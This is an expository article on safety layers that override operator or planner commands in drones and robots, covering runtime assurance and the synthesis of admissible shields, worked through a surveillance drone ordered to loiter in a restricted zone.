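# Operator commands, planners and safety layers: when an autonomous system should override its orders

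## The operator, the planner and the safety layer

Drones, self-driving cars and many robots carry out tasks without a person constantly steering them, but most still take high-level commands from a person, the operator. Software called a planner turns each command into a sequence of concrete steps. In many designs, a safety layer checks those steps and can change them before the machine acts. Engineers have reinvented this component several times, under names including runtime assurance, shielding, safety filtering, conflict resolution and emergency braking.

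A safety layer has authority over the operator, at least for a few seconds, which makes it awkward to design. If it intervenes too rarely, the machine crashes or breaks a rule. If it intervenes too often, or does the wrong thing, the operator cannot get the job done and may well switch it off. The designer must decide when the layer should intervene, what it should do instead of the commanded action, and how much of the original order the machine can still carry out.

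### From the order to the autopilot

Suppose an operator orders a surveillance drone to "monitor this location and stay there". Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019) build the main example in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* on an order of this kind. The operator sits at a ground control station that displays the drone's position, heading, airspeed, battery level and camera images. The planner turns the order into a series of waypoints for the drone to fly to or circle. The autopilot on board receives the waypoints one at a time and flies the drone to each. The order conflicts with the rules if the location lies in a restricted operating zone (ROZ), an area where flight may be dangerous and which the drone must leave within a set time.

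Researchers call this division of labour supervisory control. As the engineer Thomas Sheridan defines it, a person programs a computer from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop, measuring and correcting on its own. This works well over slow radio links because the fast feedback stays on the machine, and a delay only limits how quickly the operator can assign tasks. But the delay also means that the operator often cannot correct a dangerous step in time, which is one reason to build a safety check into the machine.

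Such a check can sit at several points along the chain. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a drone design with a check at every level: task allocation, waypoints, the guidance commands that follow the waypoints, and the innermost loop that keeps the aircraft stable.

For the order to stay and watch, it matters a good deal whether the system checks the command, the plan or each action. A check on the command can refuse it before the drone moves, but it would also refuse an order that a good planner could have met by watching from outside the zone. A check on the plan can find the waypoint where the drone would overstay. However, it relies on a forecast, which wind or a weak battery may make wrong. A check on each action uses the drone's actual position and speed, but it usually has no record of what the operator wanted.

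Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, make a similar distinction for robots whose planner is a large pretrained model. Their "decision gate" screens plans and can block one, request a new one or ask the user what they meant. Their "action gate" constrains the motor commands. They argue for both because a filter on motor commands cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in context, and a screen on plans cannot prevent a collision caused by a disturbance partway through. But they also warn that the caution of the two gates can accumulate. They imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule at the decision gate would reject the plan and freeze the robot with the pan in its grip. If the action gate can instead increase the clearance from the 0.3 metres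 needed to avoid a collision to 1.0 metre, the robot can put the pan down somewhere else. This is only a thought experiment in a position paper, but it shows that stopping is not always the safe choice.

### Why operators delegate, and how errors get in

Planning a route waypoint by waypoint takes a lot of attention, especially with several aircraft in the air. Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can handle. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for drone fleets, bases fan-out on how long a drone stays usefully active and how long the operator has to spend interacting with it. In its simplest version, fan-out is the first time divided by the second, so a drone that works for ten minutes on two minutes of attention gives a fan-out of five.

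The number of robots one person can supervise varies with the task, the interface and the behaviour of the swarm, according to *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones, one of which vanished, then reported its colour and rated their workload. When the number of drones fell slightly, people tended to report at least as much workload as when it stayed the same. Increases of eight drones lowered accuracy. The study tested only watching, which software can largely take over, so its results probably reveal little about the harder work of assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. However, there is also evidence of overload from the field. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, reports that one person supervised 100 robots in field studies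 for a US military research programme, but that person's workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

Operators give the goal and leave the details to the planner. Humphrey and colleagues list the ways an unsafe step can arise without anyone meaning harm. The operator may overlook a rule because they are tired or overloaded, or because they do not know exactly how the planner will execute the command. The planner may break a rule because of a software error or because its designers never gave it that rule. Or the planner may produce a correct waypoint that is then corrupted in the radio link or in the software that converts messages between formats.

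*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an operator writes a one-sentence request, such as to check some houses because one might be on fire, and a language model turns it into routes for up to five drones. In an early prototype, the model also wrote the code that allocated the routes, and one model silently rescaled the coordinates, which shifted every route. The team then moved the geometry into fixed software. The finished system found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions. The operator can check the waypoints on a map before the drones leave, but nobody has tested whether operators would notice an error in them. A safety layer might not help either, because a shifted route may not break any safety rule.

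### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is the usual way to handle a planner that nobody can fully trust. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a NASA report (Brat and Pai, 2023), describes the basic pattern. A complex main function, perhaps a machine-learning system, performs the task while a monitor watches its inputs, outputs or internal computation. When the monitor detects a condition that could violate safety, a switch disconnects the main function and connects a simpler, trusted backup, which may offer a reduced service. The idea goes back at least to the Simplex architecture, which software engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described in the mid-1990s.

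Runtime assurance is attractive because engineers have to verify only the small monitor and backup, not the large planner. Slagel, White and colleagues argue in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* that inspection, simulation and testing either lack rigour or take too long to cover every case. In civil aviation, "extremely improbable" means rarer than about one event in a billion flight hours, and no test campaign lasts that long. A monitor and a backup can be simple enough for a mathematical proof, and the proof still holds if the planner changes because it treats the planner as a black box.

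For the proof to work, the monitor must act before the rule is broken. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no driver could stop it in time. The car is safe only if it can still stop, which requires v² ≤ 2ad, where v is its speed, a is its maximum braking and d is its distance to the wall. The states that meet this stricter condition form the safe set. At each step, the monitor computes the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The backup can keep the machine inside the safe set from any point in it.

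Engineers often cannot calculate the safe set for a complicated machine in advance. Instead, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the next state and check that it ends in a state where the machine can remain, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane.

The guarantee depends on its assumptions, and it no longer holds if the model of the machine differs much from the real one or if the monitor checks too rarely. Slagel and colleagues used a theorem prover to try to prove that the gap between one drone and another following it never falls below a minimum. They completed the proof only after adding an upper limit on the time between checks, a requirement they discovered while working on it. Specialists also disagree about how far the pattern excuses the main function from ordinary scrutiny. The industry standard ASTM F3269-21 supports using it around functions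 that have not been through traditional certification, whereas Brat and Pai hold that the usual obligations remain.

### Forms of intervention, and two ways to be wrong

An intervention is any change the safety layer makes to its input, but interventions differ a lot in how much of the command they keep. The layer can refuse a plan and leave the planner to find another. It can replace a single action with a fallback, such as hovering. It can also adjust the action, which is common for continuous inputs like steering or thrust. In that case it looks for the safe input closest to the one it received, typically by minimising the squared difference between them. Or it can take over and give the backup control for a while. An intervention that discards the commanded action altogether is an override.

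Adjustment disturbs the operator least and gives smooth motion, but it requires more computation and more mathematics. Switching is easier to verify, but it can make the machine jerk back and forth between two controllers, and passengers notice when a car can intervene only by braking fully. With either method, one can count deviations, the time steps in which the machine departs from the planner's command, and measure the recovery, the time until it follows the planner again. A layer that lets most safe behaviour through unchanged has high permissiveness.

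The monitor can miss a real danger, or it can intervene when there is none, which pilots call a nuisance activation. A larger safety margin makes the first error rarer and the second more frequent. The right balance depends on the consequences of each error, which Hobbs and colleagues illustrate by comparing a lift with a fighter aircraft. Lift doors that reopen for nobody delay passengers by a few seconds, and passengers can take the stairs instead, whereas doors that close on a person injure someone. In the fighter, an unnecessary manoeuvre interrupts the mission, so the acceptable rate of false alarms is very low. Needless interventions also make the system less safe, because people turn off a system that raises too many false alarms, and it then can't respond to real dangers.

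### Safety and liveness

The rules the safety layer has enforced so far are all what computer scientists call safety properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and if it does happen, one can identify the moment. "Never spend more than two time steps in the zone" is such a rule. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the drone reaches the location. No finite stretch of flight can break such a rule, since the drone might still get there later.

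Taken literally, "stay there" is also a safety property, and it contradicts the time limit. Few operators would mean it that way. Humphrey and colleagues say the operator would expect the drone to keep following the order as far as possible, "leaving the ROZ when necessary and returning whenever possible". Returning again and again is a liveness property, which a layer that checks only safety does not enforce. A drone that landed outside the zone and never took off again would still satisfy the time limit.

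Designers can get around this by attaching a deadline to the goal, which turns it into a safety property. For example, "return to the landing site within ten steps of a low-battery signal" can be breached at a definite moment. Designers can also have the layer deviate from the planner as little as possible and trust that the planner's steps serve the operator's goal. This second approach is the usual one, but the smallest changes at each step may not add up to the best way of carrying out the order.

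A more direct approach is to enforce the goal along with the rules. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, explain why few had tried this. For safety alone, there are practical methods for computing a shield, a safety layer for step-by-step decisions, that permits every safe action. The same approach doesn't work for liveness, the requirement that the system eventually make progress, because delaying progress by one more step is always allowed. Their shield works on planners that assign a probability to each possible action, and it shifts the probabilities towards actions that make progress. A single parameter sets how strongly it does this. The user can change the parameter during operation, for example to steer a robot towards its charging station when the battery is nearly empty and otherwise leave it to its task. They demonstrated this on a simulated robot moving about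 a grid, which is a simpler setting than a drone flying over a real zone.

### When the machine does something else

A correct intervention can still cause trouble if the operator does not understand it. Human-factors researchers call it an automation surprise when an automated system does something its user did not expect. A common cause is mode error, in which the user believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. An operator who tells a drone to stay and then sees it fly off may conclude that the order was lost and resend it.

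In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one driver who supervises Tesla's Full Self-Driving software said the car handles a route in a particular way and then "out of the blue it does something different". How people react depends partly on whether they learn the reason. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026), a study of passengers' responses to odd behaviour by in-vehicle systems, separates surprise, which passes quickly because the reason becomes clear, from confusion, where no reason appears, and from frustration, where the system also blocks what the person wants to do. A safety layer that overrides an order without giving a reason risks frustrating the operator, because it both blocks the order and leaves the operator without an explanation.

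### Questions for each case

Five questions bring out how one safety layer differs from another.

1. What triggers the intervention? It may be the crossing of a fixed boundary, a forecast that the fallback will soon come too late, or a judgement that the plan makes no sense.

2. What replaces the command? A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. Rules may also collide, as when an aircraft climbs away from the ground and in doing so leaves the area it must stay inside.

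3. Are the operator and the planner told? *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) proposes that a vehicle explain unexpected behaviour both during the event and afterwards. The planner needs the news as well, or it will go on issuing steps from a position that the machine never reached.

4. How does control return? Some layers let go as soon as the danger condition ends. Others hold on until a separate release condition is met, which may be a fixed time or a human decision. The basic pattern leaves this open: in the plain version that Slagel and colleagues formalise, the backup may run for as long as it likes. They add a second monitor for the way back, so that a drone dodging another aircraft resumes its task once the two have passed each other by a set distance.

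5. Who can cancel the intervention? Hobbs and colleagues report that the ability to turn a collision-avoidance system off helped pilots to trust it. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, define their guardrail as something that no command can bypass. An operator with an off switch can correct a mistaken intervention, and can equally remove the protection at the moment when it was right.

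## A surveillance drone ordered to stay in a restricted zone

The order to monitor a location and stay there comes from an example that Humphrey and colleagues first published in 2016. It is small enough to work through by hand, and researchers still use it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) repeats it almost word for word.

### The map and the six rules

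The map has 15 numbered waypoints, and lines connect those between which the drone can fly directly. Three tall buildings are obstacles. Two ground sensors report possible targets, and the operator may also want to watch two other places. The drone can observe the second sensor's surroundings and both places from several nearby waypoints. The map also marks the ROZ, the path of a possible adversary, and the region with reliable radio communication.

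Time passes in steps. At each step the planner sends one waypoint, and a shield between the planner and the autopilot either passes it on or replaces it. The shield enforces six rules:

1. The drone may fly only to a waypoint directly connected to the one it is at.
2. It may not stay at a location with unreliable communication.
3. It must leave the ROZ within 2 steps.
4. It may not visit locations on the adversary's path more than once in any 3 steps.
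5. If a ground sensor reports a possible target, the drone must visit a suitable waypoint within 7 steps. This is location 1 for the first sensor and any of locations 5 to 8 for the second.
6. Once the battery is low, the drone must return to the landing site at location 14 within 10 steps.

The shield intervenes only when a breach would otherwise become unavoidable. If the low-battery signal comes when the drone is four steps from the landing site, the planner can ignore it for six steps, and the shield will turn the drone around only on the seventh. This leaves the planner as much freedom as possible but leaves no margin for a headwind.

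The sensor rule can have the opposite effect. An alert may come at any time, so the shield has to keep the drone where it could still respond within 7 steps. In principle, the shield may therefore overrule an order before either sensor reports anything.

### The order to loiter, step by step

The drone starts at location 3, outside the zone, and the operator orders it to monitor location 12. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) uses the same map and places locations 11 and 12 inside the zone. It also clarifies the time limit, under which a drone that has spent two steps in the zone must be outside it at the next step. The first five steps below follow the trace Humphrey and colleagues describe, and the sixth continues the pattern.

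| Step | Operator's order | Waypoint from the planner | Where the drone goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | Monitor 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | Monitor 12 | 12 (loiter) | 15 |
| 4 | Go to 13 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | Go back to 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 6 | Go to 13 | 13 | 14 |

The shield accepts the first two waypoints. It has to reject the order to loiter because the drone has already used its two permitted steps, one at location 11 and the other on arriving at 12. It sends the drone to location 15 instead.

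The planner receives no update about this and continues as if the drone were at 12. When the operator asks for location 13, the planner sends 13, which is one flight from 12. But the drone is at 15, which has no direct connection to 13, so the shield sends it to 14. (The paper describes 14 as on the way to 15, where the drone already is. This is apparently a slip for 13, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues repeat it.) The operator then wants the drone to return to 12. According to the planner's record, this is again a single flight, but from 14 the shield can only send the drone back to 15.

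After the order to loiter, the planner makes no further mistakes. Each of its waypoints would be legal if the drone were where the planner has recorded it, but the drone reaches none of them. The operator asks for 12 and 13 in turn, while the drone flies back and forth between 15 and 14, obeying all of the rules. This can go on forever. The override has prevented one breach of the time limit but made every later order fail.

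### Why no shield can promise to catch up

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues designed the first shields, which were meant for hardware such as controllers on a chip. They called these shields k-stabilizing. After the system produces a wrong output, a k-stabilizing shield may deviate from the system's outputs for at most k consecutive steps, whatever the system does next.

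Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with traffic lights at a crossing. The two roads may never both have green, and both must have red for a step before green switches from one road to the other. Suppose a faulty controller commands green for both roads, then for the first road only. One possible shield corrects the fault by giving green to only the second road. It must then give both roads red before the first can have green, so it deviates from the controller's commands for two steps. A better shield corrects the fault by giving both roads red. It can then follow any legal command at the next step, so it deviates for only one step.

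The drone's map has no equivalent of a red light for both roads. Judging by the trace, locations 12, 13, 14 and 15 are the corners of a square, and the drone can fly along the sides but not diagonally across. If the drone is at one corner and the planner orders it to the opposite one, it can't get there in a single step.

The loop in the table does not prove that every shield would fail, because a shield that held the drone at 15 in step 4 would have broken it. The order for 12 in step 5 would then have been one flight away. But the planner could have repeated the order for 13 instead, and the drone would still have been at the wrong corner. The shield has to choose the drone's move before it receives the next order, and moving to either 14 or 12 fails if that order is for the other. A planner that chose its orders to defeat the shield, using the whole map, could keep the drone from catching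 up indefinitely. Humphrey and colleagues therefore conclude that no k-stabilizing shield exists for this map, however large k is.

The original shield, designed by Bloem and colleagues, had another weakness. If a second wrong output came while the shield was recovering from the first, it switched to a fail-safe mode in which it still enforced the rules but no longer tried to keep deviations short. This may be acceptable for a circuit that rarely fails. But if a drone's operator repeated a forbidden order during the recovery, the drone could keep deviating from the planner's commands for the rest of the flight.

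### Counting on a cooperative planner

Humphrey and colleagues respond with an "admissible shield". If the shield can guarantee recovery within some number of steps, it guarantees the smallest number possible. If it can't, it chooses the correction that would let the drone rejoin the planner soonest if the next orders happened to help. It keeps trying to recover no matter how many wrong orders arrive.

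Suppose the drone is at 14 but the planner has recorded it at 13. If the operator now orders the drone to loiter at 13, the shield can send it there, which ends the deviation. An order to return to an earlier waypoint may also let the drone's position match the record again. The operator doesn't need to know about the deviation to give either order.

Recovery can still take a while. On the 15-waypoint map, a shield for the first four rules can recover within five steps if the planner's orders help. A shield for the connection and battery rules needs up to seven. (The next section describes how a computer derives these shields.)

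The definition covers both certain and possible recoveries, but it doesn't measure how likely a possible one is. Suppose each new order has a 50% chance of naming a waypoint the drone can reach directly. The drone then rejoins the planner after two more orders on average, or after ten if the chance is 10%. Neither case has an upper limit on the number of orders. The shield doesn't use such probabilities either. When it can't guarantee recovery, it chooses a correction that would end the deviation in one step after some unusual order over one that would end it in two steps after almost any order. An operator might well prefer the second correction.

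Only recovery requires the operator and planner to cooperate. The six rules hold whatever they do, as long as the model of the drone is correct.

### If the operator keeps ordering the drone to stay

The loop occurs only if the operator keeps changing the order. In the simpler case, the operator wants to watch location 12 and gives no other order, and the planner sends 12 at every step.

The shield behaves as before up to step 3, when it sends the drone to 15. In step 4 the planner sends 12 again. The drone has been outside the zone, so the two-step limit restarts. Assuming that the drone can fly back the way it came and that no other rule interferes, 12 is a legal waypoint and the shield has to let it through. The drone stays at 12 for a second step, and then the shield sends it out again. From step 4 onwards, the drone's positions are 12, 12, 15, repeating.

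The drone is at the location for two steps out of three, or about 67% of the time. More generally, if the drone may spend L steps in the zone and each detour takes D steps outside it, the share is L / (L + D). This holds only if the location is next to the edge of the zone. With a detour of two steps, the share falls to 50%. The route in also matters. On its first visit the drone got only one step at 12, because it came through 11. If the planner had brought it in through 15, it would have had two.

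These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper. They are in steps rather than minutes, and a real drone would lose part of each step flying between the waypoints. However, time away from 12 is not necessarily wasted if the target is within the camera's view from 15.

This is close to what the operator would want, but the drone returns only because the planner sends waypoint 12 at every step and the shield must forward any legal waypoint. If the planner sent the loiter order only once and then waited, the drone would not return.

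It is less clear that whoever wrote the zone rule would want this. The drone spends 20 of every 30 steps in the zone, because the rule limits the length of each visit but not the total exposure. The rule about the adversary's path avoids this problem by counting visits over a window of time. If the zone rule allowed no more than two steps in any six, the drone could be at location 12 for at most a third of the time. The shield enforces whichever rule the designer writes, so the designer has to decide how much risk the surveillance is worth.

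Short deviations do not always preserve the operator's goal. Könighofer and colleagues describe a controller that allocates two resources and sometimes grants both when it may grant only one. Their shield corrects this by withholding the first resource for a single step each time. But if the fault recurs and the shield always makes the same correction, the first resource is never available, although the controller alone would have granted it repeatedly. The loop in the table has the same defect, because the planner records repeated visits to 12 but the drone never returns there.

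They therefore describe a liveness-preserving shield. If the planner's own outputs would achieve certain goals, the shield's corrections must not prevent this. It does not make a planner pursue a goal that the planner neglects, unlike the shield of Anand and colleagues. Such a shield might have to send the drone to 12 while the planner was directing it to 13. However, the designer has to specify the goals when building the shield, and the operator may choose a location during the flight.

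The drone may have several legal ways out of the zone. An admissible shield compares them only by how soon the drone could return to following the planner, and ignores what the camera can see from each. *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) studies teams of drones in a warehouse and lets the designer assign a cost to each replacement of one output by another. For the surveillance drone, the designer could assign a low cost to replacing 12 with 15, if 15 has a good view of the target, and higher costs to the other exits.

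### Telling the planner where the drone is

The drone can fall behind indefinitely only because the planner works from the wrong position. That assumption is strange for a drone, since the operator's ground station displays its actual position. The operator could see the drone at 15 while the planner kept sending waypoints as if it were at 12.

The assumption makes more sense for the hardware that shields originally protected, where the shield changes a signal after it has left the circuit and the circuit cannot detect the change. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared data connection. They added a bug that made the arbiter start a new transfer one step too early, before the previous one had finished. The shield blocked the start. The arbiter still counted through the four steps of the blocked transfer, after which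 it matched the shield again. The mismatch ended by itself because a transfer has a fixed length, whereas an operator's orders may never return to a point where the drone can catch up.

Now suppose the planner receives the drone's true position after every step. In step 4 the operator asks for 13, and the planner's recorded position for the drone is 15. The planner sends 14 and then 13. Both waypoints are legal, so the shield passes them on, and the drone reaches 13 in step 5. The episode contains one deviation instead of an endless series. A late position report would weaken this benefit, since the planner might again choose a waypoint based on a position the drone had already left.

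Giving the planner only the drone's position does not stop the overrides. If the operator keeps ordering the drone to stay at 12, a planner without the time limit will send 12 every time, and the shield will overrule it at every third step. The planner also needs the rule, or at least the time the drone has left in the zone. It could then schedule the detours itself, enter through 15 to gain a step, or look for a place to watch from outside the zone. The shield would have to correct a waypoint only if it was corrupted on its way to the autopilot.

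Newer work on shielding usually includes this feedback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview in Communications of the ACM, deals with software agents that learn by trial and error and observe the current state after each action. Such an agent would see that it was at 15. The article also warns that a shield which replaces actions can disturb the learning, because the agent may credit the outcome to an action it never took. It recommends crediting the outcome to the shield's action instead. The drone's planner needs the same correction to its records.

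The shield can also act before the operator makes a decision. Könighofer and colleagues built this version for the surveillance drone in a flight simulator, where the operator chooses waypoints directly. In their example, the drone is at waypoint 11 and has been in the zone for two steps. The connected waypoints are 3, 10, 11 and 12, where 11 means staying put. The display disables 11 and 12 because of the time limit, along with all unconnected waypoints, and shows the reasons in a corner of the screen. The operator can then choose 3 or 10. Because the shield never has to override a choice, overrides can't mislead the operator about the drone's actual flight.

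However, the operator now selects waypoints one at a time, which is work the order to monitor and stay was supposed to save. A designer could avoid this by giving the list of safe waypoints to the planner. The published results for this version are computation times and the simulator demonstration, so they do not show whether operators would work better with it.

The simulator display explains why a waypoint is forbidden by finding the smallest set of rules that is enough to forbid it. The zone rule alone explains why the drone can't stay at waypoint 12, so the operator need not read the other five. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations that give more detail on request. The first shows how dangerous the current situation is, the next shows which actions are safe, and the last shows what would follow from a forbidden one.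 In the paper's example, a vehicle is four metres from an obstacle and the operator asks why it may not keep its speed. The last explanation shows that after one more step at that speed, even braking would not prevent a collision. The diagrams behind these explanations were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, which makes them easier to read. However, an operator with several drones may not have time for more than a line of text.

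### How far to rely on the operator

If the planner does not receive the true position, recovery depends on what the operator does next. Humphrey and colleagues argue that the operator and planner are not working against the shield, so the drone can probably catch up. This is plausible, but they offer no data on how operators behave after an override.

The override may affect what the operator orders next. An operator who sees the drone leave location 12 and repeats the order will help it to return. An operator who thinks something is wrong with 12, tries 13, and then changes their mind produces exactly the sequence in the table. Neither operator is hostile, and switching between two nearby locations is an ordinary way to compare them. The assumption that matters is therefore that the operator's orders will at some point name a place the drone can reach from where it actually is, which is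 a stronger assumption than the absence of bad intent.

Bharadwaj and colleagues make such an assumption explicit. They suggest that wrong outputs come in runs of limited length, and they design the shield for the worst case within that limit. They judge each output from the position the corrected system has actually reached, so the order for 13 is wrong when the drone is at 15, even though it would be legal from 12. The endless loop then counts as an endless run of wrong orders, which the assumption rules out. The designer can build to this limit, but someone still has to find out whether real operators stay within it. An attacker forging commands over the radio link would have no reason to respect the limit, and could keep the drone away from its target without making it break any rules.

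The shield in this example also accepts no command to cancel the override, so the operator can influence the drone only by sending a different order. This suits a rule that must hold without exception, but it suits the time limit in the zone less well if the operator has good reason to think that one more step at location 12 is worth the danger.

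## How the drone's safety layer is computed

The designers wrote down the six rules, and before any flight a computer program worked out from them what the shield should send in every situation, including the drone's detour to location 15. In the air, the shield only looks up its next move. The program treats the mission as a game in which the shield plays against everything it does not control: the planner, the operator, the ground sensors and the battery.

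### What a shield must do

At each step the shield reads the sensor and battery signals and the planner's waypoint, and immediately sends a waypoint to the autopilot. Humphrey and colleagues set two requirements. The waypoints that reach the autopilot must obey the rules whatever the planner does, and the shield must pass on the planner's waypoints unchanged as long as they all obey the rules. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A shield could meet the first by ignoring the planner and flying a fixed safe routine, and the second by forwarding every waypoint it receives.

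Because the requirements cover every possible planner, the program never examines the planner itself.

An output is wrong if, after it, the shield can no longer guarantee that every rule will be kept. Suppose the map had a location eleven steps from the landing site. Flying there would not itself break any of the six rules, but if the low-battery signal came on arrival, the drone could not get back within the required 10 steps. The waypoint that takes it there is therefore wrong, and the shield has to replace it, even though the battery might well have lasted.

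If the battery lasts, the flight there and back breaks no rule. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, argues that the 2017 definition of a shield would let such a lucky flight through. The objection depends on how one reads the definition. Könighofer and colleagues summarise it as saying that a shield leaves the planner's output unchanged if the planner breaks no rules. But in their formal text, a flight is already wrong once its safety depends on luck, and on that reading there is no disagreement.

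### Rules as automata

The program represents the rules as automata so that it can calculate with them. An automaton is a set of states with a table that gives the next state for each possible event. The zone rule needs four states: outside the zone, first step inside, second step inside, and error. A waypoint inside the zone moves the automaton to the next state, and a waypoint outside returns it to the first, but the automaton can't leave the error state once it enters. The drone obeys the rule as long as the automaton never reaches the error state.

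The automaton for the rule about connected waypoints has one state per waypoint plus an error state, for a total of 16 on the 15-waypoint map. The program then combines the automata for all the rules into one, whose states record everything needed to check every rule. The rule against staying at locations with unreliable communication adds no states, because the automaton already records where the drone is. The zone rule raises the total from 16 to 19, since only locations inside the zone need separate states for the first and second step.

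The states are the shield's memory, and some rules require more memory than others. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) study rules that limit how quickly something changes. A limit on how far a drone may move in one step requires the shield to remember one past position, and a limit on how much its speed may change requires two past positions. They prove that a rule of order k requires exactly k past states. Once the automaton includes these, the rest of the calculation is the same as for simpler rules.

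### Situations that are already lost

Some states are already lost before the automaton reaches the error state. To find them, the program analyses a game played on the automaton. In each round, an opponent picks the signals, such as a sensor alert, and then the player picks a waypoint. The player loses if the automaton reaches the error state.

The program starts with all the other states. It deletes each state in which some signal would leave the player with no waypoint that leads to a remaining state. Deleting a state may make others fail this test, so the program repeats the step until it finds nothing more to delete. The states that remain form the winning region, from which the player can obey the rules forever. An output is wrong if it takes the automaton out of this region.

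The calculation for the battery rule alone can be done by hand. Let t be the number of steps left after the low-battery signal and d the number of steps to the landing site. The player has lost if d is 2 or more with one step left, 3 or more with two steps left, and so on, so the surviving states have d ≤ t. Before the signal, the program also deletes any location with d > 10, because the signal might still come.

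The game does not include the probability of a signal. The program assumes that a signal will come at the worst possible moment if it can, which gives a guarantee but may forbid many flights that would have ended well. Shields that tolerate a small risk use a different calculation.

### What the planner may have meant

In the first of its five steps, the program builds a violation monitor, which follows the planner's waypoints and registers any that leave the winning region. A wrong order has no legal next state, so the monitor cannot determine which state the planner is in. Humphrey and colleagues therefore have it track, in parallel, the states that would result from every legal order the planner might have meant.

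The example has two on/off signals and three states, F, S and T. In F, the planner may leave both signals off and stay in F, or switch both on and move to S. In S and T, both signals must be on, and the state moves from S to T and from T back to F. So the signals must always match, and they come on for three steps at a time. The table shows which states the monitor follows after each output.

| States followed so far | Both off | Only one on | Both on |
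|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | F, S (wrong) | S |
| S | T (wrong) | T (wrong) | T |
| T | F (wrong) | F (wrong) | F |
| F, S | F | F, S, T (wrong) | S, T |
| S, T | F, T (wrong) | F, T (wrong) | F, T |
| F, T | F | F, S (wrong) | F, S |
| F, S, T | F | F, S, T (wrong) | F, S, T |

(For a wrong output when the monitor is following F and T, the published table lists all three states, but the paper's own rule gives only F and S.)

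Suppose the planner is in F and switches on only one signal. The correct output may have been both off or both on, so the monitor follows F and S. If both signals are off at the next step, the planner must have been in F, because S does not allow this. If both are on, either state is still possible, and the monitor now follows S and T. If only one is on again, neither state allows it, so the monitor registers a second error.

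The monitor registers an error only if the planner's output is inconsistent with every state the monitor is tracking. Könighofer and colleagues call this rule "innocent until proved guilty" in their 2015 paper on the first shields. The rule prevents the shield from correcting the planner merely because of a wrong assumption about an earlier error.

The approach assumes that the planner's intended order was legal, which fits a garbled radio message better than an operator who meant what they ordered. After the forbidden order to loiter at 12, the monitor follows the states that the drone could legally have reached. These exclude location 12, where the planner has recorded the drone. The monitor may therefore register a later order as a new error even though it would be legal from 12. The 2015 paper mentions a more cautious variant in which the monitor follows every state after an error, but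 this makes it slower to detect the next one.

The monitor also contains a counter that runs from 0 to 2. At 0, the shield must copy the planner's waypoint. A wrong output sets the counter to 2, which starts the recovery and allows the shield to deviate. The counter stays at 2 until the shield signals that it is ready to finish, then drops to 1 and, if no further error occurs, to 0. Könighofer and colleagues later replaced the counter with a yes/no flag.

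### From the monitors to the finished shield

The second step is to build a deviation monitor, which has only two states. They record whether the shield's last waypoint matched the planner's.

In the third step, the program combines the two monitors with another copy of the rules to set up a larger safety game. The violation monitor tracks the planner's orders, while the copy of the rules tracks where the drone actually flies. The opponent now chooses the planner's waypoint and the signals, and the shield then chooses the waypoint for the autopilot. The shield loses if the drone breaks a rule or if it deviates from the planner's orders while the counter is at 0. The program solves this game by deleting lost states as before, and keeps every winning move so that it can choose among them later.

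A shield could win this game by staying in recovery forever and never returning control to the planner. The fourth step prevents this with a Büchi game, in which the player must reach certain states infinitely often. Here, those are the states where the counter is 1 or 0, so every recovery must end.

The 2015 method had no such condition. It set a fixed limit of k steps, starting with k = 1, and tried again with a higher limit each time it found no shield. On the drone's map, where no limit works, the search would have continued until it reached a maximum set by the user.

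In the fifth step, the program solves the Büchi game and chooses the shield's moves. It first marks the states in which recovery is over, then those from which the shield can end recovery in one step whatever the opponent does, then in two steps, and so on. The number of steps for each marked state is the shortest recovery the shield can guarantee from there, and the shield makes the moves that achieve it. For the remaining states, the program looks for the quickest recovery possible if the opponent cooperates. The result is the admissible strategy, which relies on the opponent's cooperation only in states where the shield cannot guarantee recovery.

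The three-state example already needs this kind of help. Suppose the planner switches on only one signal in F and then keeps both on for a long time. The monitor tracks F and S, then S and T, then F and T, and repeats this cycle without ever determining which state the planner is in. When the planner switches both signals off, the shield may be partway through its own three steps and have to deviate again. The planner can keep both signals on for any length of time, so no fixed limit on recovery is possible. Humphrey and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but it follows from the table.

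The shield still has to choose between two corrections for the original error. If it leaves both signals off and the planner does the same at the next step, their outputs match again at that step. If it switches both on, it must keep them on for two more steps, so recovery takes at least that long. An admissible shield therefore leaves both off.

### Recovery lengths and computing times

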